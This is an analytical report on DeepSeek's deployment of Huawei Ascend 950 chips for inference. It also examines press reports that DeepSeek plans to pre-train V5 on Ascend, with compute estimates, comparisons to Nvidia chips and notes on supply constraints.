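The two companies also defined two network designs together, SuperPoD Flex and UBL128. In its announcement, DeepSeek thanked Huawei's engineers for support "without reservation" and described joint work on a 128-chip SuperPoD built from the 950. UBL128 is probably the network for that system. DeepSeek's live figures from December come from a machine with UBL128 in its name, so the design was in production within about two months of the announcement.

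A 128-chip system suits inference for a model of V4.1-Flash's size. In its published decode tests, DeepSeek spread the model over 64 chips, each holding six of the 384 routed experts and a copy of the shared expert. Two such groups would fit in one SuperPoD.

A 128-chip system is small for pre-training. A cluster of 2,048 chips, the number DeepSeek used for V3, would need 16 of these systems, compared with six of the 910C's 384-chip SuperPoDs, so more of the traffic would cross the slower network between systems. DeepSeek could avoid some of this by training on Huawei's 1,024-chip version.

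### DeepInfer

On 20 October DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the inference system it uses to run its own services, with support for both Nvidia and Ascend. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek开源推理框架DeepInfer，兼容英伟达与昇腾，为V4.1 Flash提供高吞吐低延迟服务* (2026) lists its main features, which include splitting a model across chips and predicting extra tokens in advance. On 1 December DeepSeek added the code it uses in production on Ascend.

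One addition was asynchronous scheduling, in which the server's CPU prepares the next step while the chips calculate the current one. This deals with the same kind of CPU delay that slowed Huawei's training of Pangu Ultra MoE in 2025.

The public version differs slightly from the one DeepSeek runs. According to Chu, it provides offline inference, which processes prepared batches of prompts, so a company would apparently have to build its own system to receive live requests. It also leaves out some hand-written low-level code in FlashMLA. 钛媒体, citing DeepSeek's documentation, reports that the omission makes the whole system up to 5% slower.

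In July, Yu needed twelve patches to run two versions of V4-Flash on older Ascend chips. DeepInfer could spare customers much of that work, but only if they have 950 chips and want to run V4.1-Flash, the only model Chu lists as supported.

### V4.1-Flash in live service

DeepSeek says Ascend 950 chips are handling large-scale user traffic for V4.1-Flash. It has not said how many chips it uses or what share of the traffic these chips serve, but it has published operating figures from 950DT machines. *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950* (Faisal, 2026) describes these figures as a two-hour snapshot from 1 December.

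| Measurement | Live result |
|---|---|
| Average input | 98,440 tokens |
| Median time to first token | 277 milliseconds |
| Time to first token for 90% of requests | Up to 459 milliseconds |
| Output speed for one user | 137.9 tokens per second |
| Prefill speed per chip at full load, new tokens only | 26,030 tokens per second |
| The same, including cached tokens | 929,600 tokens per second |
| Share of input tokens already in the cache | 97.2% |

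The prefill speed of 929,600 tokens a second, which 凤凰网科技 reports with the cache figures, mostly counts tokens from earlier turns of a conversation or repeated instructions, whose stored results the system fetched. In an average request, the chips had to process only about 2,760 new tokens, rather than all 98,000, to produce the first token within 277 milliseconds. That response time is still very good for users.

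V4.1-Flash also needs much less computation than R1, using 8 billion weights for each input token compared with R1's 37 billion. In Huawei's 2025 tests of R1, a 910C processed 5,655 input tokens a second. Multiplying tokens per second by active weights gives almost the same result for both chips, about 210 trillion weight uses a second. This leaves out attention, which takes much more work on DeepSeek's longer inputs. Even so, most of the apparent gain in prefill speed since 2025 comes from the model rather than the chip.

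DeepSeek calculated that this traffic would bring in 117.9 yuan (about $17.60) per chip per hour at its off-peak prices, at 80% load according to 赵. Bloomberg's figures for the order imply a price of at most $16,000 per chip. At that price and with constant demand, a chip would earn back its purchase cost in about 38 days, not counting power, buildings and other equipment. DeepSeek therefore has a strong commercial reason to use new 950DTs for inference first. A long training run on thousands of them would mean giving up a lot of revenue, unless DeepSeek had more chips than its customers needed.

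### Ascend and Nvidia under different loads

赵 compares the revenue per chip with 318.1 yuan for an unnamed competitor, probably Nvidia's B200 or GB200. By that measure, a 950DT earns about 37% as much. 钛媒体 read the following approximate decode speeds from DeepSeek's published charts. Both tests used 64 chips, a context of about 130,000 tokens and the same assumptions about predicted tokens.

| Requests per chip | 950DT, tokens per second | B200, tokens per second | 950DT as a share of B200 |
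|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 93% |
| 32 | 6,800 | 10,500 | 65% |
| 64 | 8,400 | 17,900 | 47% |
| 256 | 9,900 | 27,600 | 36% |

With only eight requests, both chips spend much of their time on fixed delays, such as waiting for messages, so the B200's extra power hardly helps. As the number of requests grows, the chips have more data to read and more calculations to do, and the 950DT reaches its limit first. Its throughput rises by less than a fifth between 64 and 256 requests, while the B200's rises by more than half.

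钛媒体 estimates that DeepSeek's live service probably runs at around 64 requests per chip, but notes that DeepSeek has not disclosed the number. At that load, each user would receive about 130 tokens a second, close to the 138 that DeepSeek reports. If the estimate is right, DeepSeek needs roughly two 950DTs to replace one B200 in decode. In prefill, the 950DT reached about 37% of the B200's speed at every batch size, so DeepSeek would need nearly three.

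These results are better than the chips' specifications suggest, since the 950DT has less than a fifth of the B200's peak FP8 speed. This is partly because memory bandwidth limits much of the decode work, and the B200 has only about twice the 950DT's bandwidth. DeepSeek's software also uses a larger share of the 950DT's arithmetic speed than of the B200's.

### What DeepSeek has prepared for training

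In September, DeepSeek announced that every TileLang kernel it uses in training has a high-performance version on Ascend, which is the clearest sign that it was preparing to train on the chips. Training includes the backward pass, so the company must have Ascend versions of at least the backward kernels it writes in TileLang. This is a considerable advance on April, when it reported testing only V4's method for expert traffic on Ascend.

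The statement covers less than a full training system. DeepSeek wrote most but not all of V4's training kernels in TileLang, and did not say which of the published libraries contain code for the backward pass. 雷峰网 points out that DeepSeek would also have to replace every call to Nvidia's NCCL library with Huawei's HCCL. A mistake there could ruin a training run without causing a crash. DeepEP carries only the traffic between experts, so it is not a substitute for HCCL.

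Shan and Patel describe Huawei's software ecosystem as "already mature and well developed". This is fair for inference on the 950, which DeepSeek now runs for paying customers. There is no comparable evidence for training, because DeepSeek has not reported model FLOPs utilization (MFU), a loss curve or a failure rate for any run on these chips. Even months of serving customers would not show that thousands of chips can train one model together.

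The gap with Nvidia is also likely to be wider in training than in inference, because training depends more on raw arithmetic speed. Tech Buzz China estimates that one GB300, Nvidia's newer chip, does the inference work of about three 950DTs but the training work of eight to ten. These figures come from a model of the hardware, not measurements. If they are roughly right, a cluster of 10,000 950DTs would train a model about as fast as 1,000 to 1,250 GB300s.

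## The V5 plan reported on 3 November 2026

About five weeks after DeepSeek published its software for the Ascend 950, two Chinese outlets reported on the same day that it plans to train V5 on Huawei's chips. STAR Market Daily reported a plan to pre-train the model on Ascend chips. Caiwen named the Ascend 950 and the year 2027. Many later articles combined the two reports.

### What STAR Market Daily reported

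The article, which 东方财富网 republished, covers the plan in only two sentences. Several people in the supply chain told the reporter that DeepSeek plans to pre-train V5 on Ascend chips. The reporter added that Ascend had until then mainly handled inference for DeepSeek's models. STAR Market Daily did not give the type or number of chips, the size of the model or a date. Its Chinese wording means roughly that the pre-training will be "based on" Ascend, which does not rule out some use of Nvidia chips, for example in test runs.

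TechNode's English summary omits the most important word, "pre-train". It says only that DeepSeek plans to "train" V5 on Ascend, which, given the Shenzhen project, could mean a few hours of post-training. STAR Market Daily was more careful, noting that the Shenzhen work had not involved pre-training.

The rest of the article recounts DeepSeek's use of Ascend. It skips from the Lunar New Year deployment of 2025 to the release of V4 in April 2026, leaving out DeepSeek's reported failure to train R2 on Ascend. The newspaper may have left this out because neither company ever confirmed it, or because it was embarrassing for Huawei. A reader who knew only this article would think V5 was DeepSeek's first attempt to train a major model on Ascend.

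STAR Market Daily also wrote that success with V5 would show for the first time that a top Chinese model can be pre-trained on Chinese chips. Whether it would be the first depends on what counts as a top model. Huawei and China Telecom had already pre-trained very large models on Ascend, and in 2026 the delivery company Meituan said it had trained a model of V4-Pro's size on Chinese chips.

### What Caiwen added

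Caiwen's report seems to have come first. 金融界's *DeepSeekV5被曝计划采用华为昇腾950训练，项目指向2027年落地* (2026) is a short AI-generated summary of it, posted at 11:37, almost three hours before 东方财富网 posted STAR Market Daily's text. Radar Digital's *DeepSeek V5 could be trained with Huawei Ascend 950 in 2027* (2026) gives a fuller account in English, but its details are third-hand because it is based on TrendForce's version of Caiwen's report.

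| | STAR Market Daily | Caiwen, as relayed by others |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Several people in the supply chain | People in the supply chain |
| Ascend's role in V5 | Pre-training | Core training hardware |
| Chip | Ascend, type not given | Ascend 950 |
| Date | None | 2027 |
| Ascend's earlier role at DeepSeek | Mainly inference | Only inference |
| Data centre | None | Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia, at an early stage |

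STAR Market Daily's "mainly" is safer than Caiwen's "only", because Huawei said in April that its chips had played some part in V4's training.

It is unclear what is supposed to happen in 2027. 金融界 uses the word 落地, which can mean that a project starts working or that it is complete. Radar Digital mentions a possible launch that year, while *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) refers to the training. A launch in 2027 would fit DeepSeek's usual pace, since V4 came 16 months after V3 and another 16 months would lead to August 2027.

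But moving to new chips could slow DeepSeek down. TrendForce, citing The Information, reported that V4 was several months late because DeepSeek had to rewrite parts of the model for chips from Huawei and Cambricon. Most of that work was probably for inference, and pre-training on Ascend would need more changes.

Radar Digital also reports that DeepSeek was still choosing V5's training hardware, which is hard to reconcile with a firm plan to use the 950 as the core hardware. DeepSeek may have settled on Ascend in principle without deciding which system to use or how many chips to buy, or it may have been testing Ascend while keeping Nvidia as an alternative. A supplier could see the same chip orders in either case, since DeepSeek could use those chips for inference.

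Caiwen's sources said DeepSeek made the plan because the Nvidia chips available in China could no longer fully meet the needs of its next models.

### How independent the reports are

The two reports can't be counted as separate confirmations because they may share some sources. Both outlets spoke to people in the supply chain and published within hours of each other. STAR Market Daily may also have seen Caiwen's story and called its own contacts to check it. Such a check would still be useful, but less so than confirmation from someone inside DeepSeek.

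That evening The Paper, a Shanghai news site, wrote that its own reporter had confirmed the plan. The version that 东方财富网 republished does not describe the reporter's source. Its statements about pre-training V5 on Ascend and about Ascend's earlier use for inference match STAR Market Daily almost word for word. Its statement that V5 will be DeepSeek's first model trained "natively" on the 950 closely matches 金融界's summary of Caiwen. The reporter may well have spoken to someone, but the text shows no sign of new information.

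Other articles only passed the story on. 凤凰网's *消息称DeepSeek V5计划采用华为昇腾芯片进行预训练* (2026), for example, repeats STAR Market Daily's two sentences and credits the newspaper.

As of 6 December 2026, neither DeepSeek nor Huawei seems to have confirmed or denied the plan. On 1 December, DeepSeek published its production inference code for Ascend. The announcement covers inference speed, revenue and live traffic on the 950DT, but does not mention V5 or training. The next day 凤凰网科技 quoted two unnamed people, neither of whom commented on V5. One, who was close to DeepSeek, said that working closely with Ascend and other Chinese chipmakers was one of the company's priorities for 2026. The other praised DeepSeek's progress on inference with Chinese chips.

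This silence is weak evidence either way. DeepSeek denied rumours about R2's launch date in 2025, so it sometimes corrects the press. But it does not seem to have responded publicly to the reports of the failed R2 training or the smuggled Blackwells, and it has little reason to announce a training run that might fail.

### Liang Wenfeng's remarks to investors

The only public figures attributed to DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, come from a leaked transcript that spread online. In July 2026, during DeepSeek's first fundraising round with institutional investors, Liang answered their questions in private for about four hours. According to Tech Buzz China, Bloomberg reported on 25 July that DeepSeek had paused a planned second round and that Liang was frustrated that the discussion had become public. Bloomberg's reported account makes it likely that the meeting took place and was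 leaked, but it does not prove that every number in the transcript is accurate.

Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei 950-series chips, which he considered equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Huawei had planned to offer the 950DT on its cloud only from August, so the allocation may have included future deliveries.

Tech Buzz China checked the ratio against the chips' specifications. For the 910C in 16-bit arithmetic it found about three Ascend chips to one Blackwell, and for the 950 series 4.5 to 5.1. Liang's ratio of four to one is therefore reasonable as an average, but the right number depends on the work:

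| Type of comparison | Ascend chips needed to match one Nvidia GB300 |
|---|---|
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | About 2 |
| Raw computing speed and inference output | 3 to 5 |
| Large training runs | 8 to 10 |

At the last of these ratios, 16,000 Ascend chips would train a model about as fast as 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s. An investor who applied Liang's ratio to training would have overestimated DeepSeek's Ascend capacity at least twofold.

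Tech Buzz China's analysts concluded that 16,000 chips could plausibly handle DeepSeek's inference and much of its post-training, but that DeepSeek still appeared to reserve Nvidia hardware for its most important training runs. Tech Buzz China does not quote Liang as promising to pre-train any model on Ascend. If STAR Market Daily is right, DeepSeek either changed its plans between July and November or had not told its investors about them.

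### How much computation V5 might need

Nobody has published V5's size, so V4-Pro is the best starting point. Training takes about six operations per active weight for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. V4-Pro has 49 billion active weights, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens:

6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations

Suppose that an Ascend 950 has a peak speed of 1 PFLOP/s, or 10¹⁵ operations a second, and reaches the 34% MFU of the Shenzhen run. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so each chip performs

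10¹⁵ × 0.34 × 86,400 ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a day

Dividing the first number by the second gives about 330,000 chip-days, or 33 days on 10,000 chips. A company that has reportedly ordered 160,000 of these chips could easily do that.

However, the estimate is optimistic about the chip. It assumes that each 950 performs 340 trillion useful operations a second, about the same as DeepSeek's H800s averaged during V3's pre-training (343 trillion by the same formula). Tech Buzz China's training ratio suggests that DeepSeek will find it difficult to match that rate on the 950.

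The 34% figure also comes from 16-bit training on the 910C. FP8 speeds up a chip's arithmetic but does little to shorten its slower memory operations or the time chips spend waiting for each other, so training tends to use a smaller share of the chip's peak speed. The H800's peak in FP8 is about 1,980 trillion operations a second, and V3's training reached only about 17% of that, even though DeepSeek's engineers knew those chips well. For FP8 training on the 950, 17% may be a more realistic target than 34%.

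The table shows how the result changes with different assumptions. The first row is the base estimate, and each other row differs from it only in the assumptions listed.

| Assumption | Chip-days | Time on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Model like V4-Pro, 1 PFLOP/s, 34% MFU | 330,000 | 33 days |
| Peak speed of 0.8 PFLOP/s, as one analysis of the 950DT suggests | 410,000 | 41 days |
| A quarter of the time lost to failures and restarts | 440,000 | 44 days |
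| 17% MFU | 660,000 | 66 days |
| 11.67% MFU, where the Shenzhen researchers started | 960,000 | 96 days |
| Three times as much computation as V4-Pro | 990,000 | 99 days |
| Three times the computation, 17% MFU and a quarter of the time lost | 2.6 million | 264 days |

A threefold increase is quite possible, because V4-Pro needed about three times as much computation as V3. The outcome could also be worse than in the last row, because Tech Buzz China considers it possible that large clusters of Chinese chips make training progress during only 40% of the elapsed time.

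Tech Buzz China's own estimate for a different model supports the higher figures. In that estimate, 50,000 950DTs would need about 49 days to pre-train a model like the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 104 billion active weights. The range is 33 to 146 days, depending on utilization and failures. The central figure implies about 113 trillion useful operations a second per chip, a third of the speed in the basic estimate. At that speed, 10,000 chips would take about 99 days to complete a run of V4-Pro's size. The speed may be lower because the analysts assumed 16-bit training, which probably runs at about half the FP8 speed on the 950.

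These figures cover only the final run. Before it starts, engineers train smaller models to test designs, data and settings, and Tech Buzz China estimates that the final run may account for a fifth or less of all the computing in such a project. If so, even the basic estimate rises to at least 1.65 million chip-days for the whole project. DeepSeek could run many of the experiments on Nvidia chips, but it would have to run some on Ascend, because tests on Nvidia hardware cannot reveal faults in the Ascend kernels or communication software.

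### Meituan's run on 50,000 Chinese chips

The closest known precedent for the V5 plan is Meituan's LongCat 2.0. Like V4-Pro, it has 1.6 trillion weights. It uses 48 billion of them per token on average, and Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens. That comes to about 1.0 × 10²⁵ training operations, almost the same as V4-Pro.

Meituan disclosed in June 2026 that it had used more than 50,000 Chinese chips. It did not name them but said each had less memory than an H800, which has 80 gigabytes. That rules out the 910C and the 950 series. Tech Buzz China thinks the chips were Ascend 910Bs or similar, and estimates that the run took 1.7 million chip-days, or about 33 days on the whole cluster. If so, Meituan used five times as many chip-days as the basic estimate for the 950, on older and slower hardware.

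Meituan says it never had to return to an earlier copy of the model and had no loss spike it could not recover from. It used calculations that give the same result every time and software that detects random memory errors. These claims are encouraging for DeepSeek because they concern the problems that make long training runs difficult. But outsiders cannot check them, and Meituan did not publish the run's duration, its MFU or how often chips failed.

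Meituan also seems to have designed LongCat around the weaknesses of its chips. For example, the model stores common token patterns in a block of 135 billion weights, which replaces some arithmetic with memory lookups. The engineers grouped up to 48 servers into each SuperPoD-like unit and report that this raised training throughput by about 30%. DeepSeek could make similar choices for V5, and would have more freedom to do so than if it had to adapt a finished model designed for Nvidia chips to Ascend.

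LongCat performs well below the best models in outside tests. Chips that calculate correctly would not normally make a model worse, so the gap probably comes more from Meituan's data and methods than from its hardware. But a company that trains on slower chips can run fewer experiments, which can eventually affect quality.

### Huawei's output and DeepSeek's share of it

Ten thousand chips are a small part of Huawei's production. TrendForce, citing EE Times China, reported in April that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and 1.6 million Ascend units in total. It is unclear whether "units" means dies or finished chips. If it means dies, the 910Cs would use 1.2 million, because each has two, and the remaining 400,000 would be enough for at most 200,000 two-die chips of the 950 series. If it means finished chips, Huawei could make up to a million 950s and older models.

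The 2025 baseline is just as uncertain. EE Times China describes 600,000 as double the 2025 output of 910Cs, which implies about 300,000 that year. SemiAnalysis estimated 653,000 for the same year. Published figures for Huawei's production can therefore be wrong by a factor of two, so it is hard to say how quickly DeepSeek will receive its chips.

DeepSeek also has to compete with much larger customers. Before V4's launch, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent reportedly ordered hundreds of thousands of Huawei's new chips between them, and prices rose by about 20%.

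By December the shortage had also reached Huawei's suppliers. STAR Market Daily called several and found that makers of fast connectors and other computing hardware had strong orders but not enough production capacity. Huafeng Technology, a connector maker that earned more than 60% of its 2025 revenue from Huawei, had started 13 new production lines in November to meet demand in the fourth quarter and in 2027. A training cluster needs many of these connectors, so a shortage could delay it even if the chips were ready.

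DeepSeek's reported order for at least 160,000 950DTs is much larger than the allocation Liang mentioned in July. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) places the chips in a data centre DeepSeek is building in Inner Mongolia, probably the Ulanqab site in Caiwen's report. According to Radar Digital, nothing confirms that V5's training will begin there. If construction takes most of 2027, DeepSeek would have to start V5 elsewhere or wait.

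Gerke's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* describes the planned cluster as gigawatt-scale. That seems too high for 160,000 chips. Tech Buzz China estimates that 16,000 910Cs in SuperPoDs use about 23 megawatts, so ten times as many would use about 230 megawatts. The gigawatt may be the site's eventual capacity, in which case DeepSeek expects to install far more chips than it has reportedly ordered.

Even very large Chinese sites are small by American standards. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger is one of the largest AI data centres in China, and Colossus 2 is the largest in the world. Epoch AI attributes the gap to chips rather than electricity, which China has in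 abundance. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient than Nvidia's.

### Competition from inference

DeepSeek's existing chips are probably busy. Tech Buzz China estimates that 16,000 Ascend chips could realistically process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day with V4-Pro, or 11 to 17 trillion if V4-Flash handles most requests. It puts demand from paying developers and companies at 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, excluding the free chatbot. DeepSeek therefore could not have moved 10,000 of those chips to training for a month in the summer of 2026 without turning customers away or serving them on Nvidia hardware.

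When DeepSeek uses chips for training, it gives up the revenue they could earn serving customers. It calculated that a 950DT serving V4.1-Flash brings in about $17.60 an hour. At that rate, the basic estimate of 330,000 chip-days amounts to about $140 million in lost revenue, and the pessimistic estimate of 2.6 million chip-days to about $1.1 billion. The real loss could be higher, because DeepSeek based the hourly figure on its off-peak prices, or lower, if customers would not have kept the chips busy. As more 950DTs arrive, DeepSeek will probably run out of customers for them at current prices, and training will then cost it less in lost revenue.

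With the full order of 160,000 chips, DeepSeek could handle both training and inference. Tech Buzz China thinks that 50,000 to 100,000 chips of the 950 class, available for most of a year, could be enough to develop a model like Kimi K3, including experiments. That would leave at least 60,000 for serving users. If Huawei delivers on time, DeepSeek will therefore probably have enough chips to pre-train V5 on Ascend. The choice between training and inference will be harder in early 2027, when only part of the order may have arrived.

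### The US rule on remote access

A Chinese company that could not import advanced Nvidia chips used to be able to rent them in a foreign data centre and send its data and programs there. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026), the rule requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

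The rule came 16 days after the V5 reports, so it cannot have caused the plan, although DeepSeek may have expected a similar rule. It does not affect the Nvidia chips DeepSeek already has in China, and no public report says that DeepSeek planned to train V5 in a foreign data centre, so the direct effect on V5 may be small.

The rule matters more as a limit on DeepSeek's options if Ascend fails again. In 2025 DeepSeek could go back to its Nvidia chips or rent newer ones abroad. Renting enough for a large training run would now probably require a US licence. Losing access to rented chips would be a bigger problem for models after V5, because DeepSeek's existing Nvidia chips will fall further behind the latest ones.

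Other Chinese laboratories rely more on rented chips than DeepSeek does. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major models to double to a year or more if it loses foreign access completely. Companies in that position are likely to order more Ascend chips. The rule gives DeepSeek a stronger reason to train on Ascend, but these orders could also make it wait longer for the chips.

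DeepSeek can still fall back on its own Nvidia hardware to train a moderately sized model. At V3's efficiency, the 10,000 H800s it reportedly has could pre-train another V4-Pro in about 33 days, or a model needing three times the computation in about 98 days. The several thousand Blackwells it reportedly obtained would be faster. 4,000 GB300s would match 32,000 to 40,000 950DTs for training, by Tech Buzz China's ratio.
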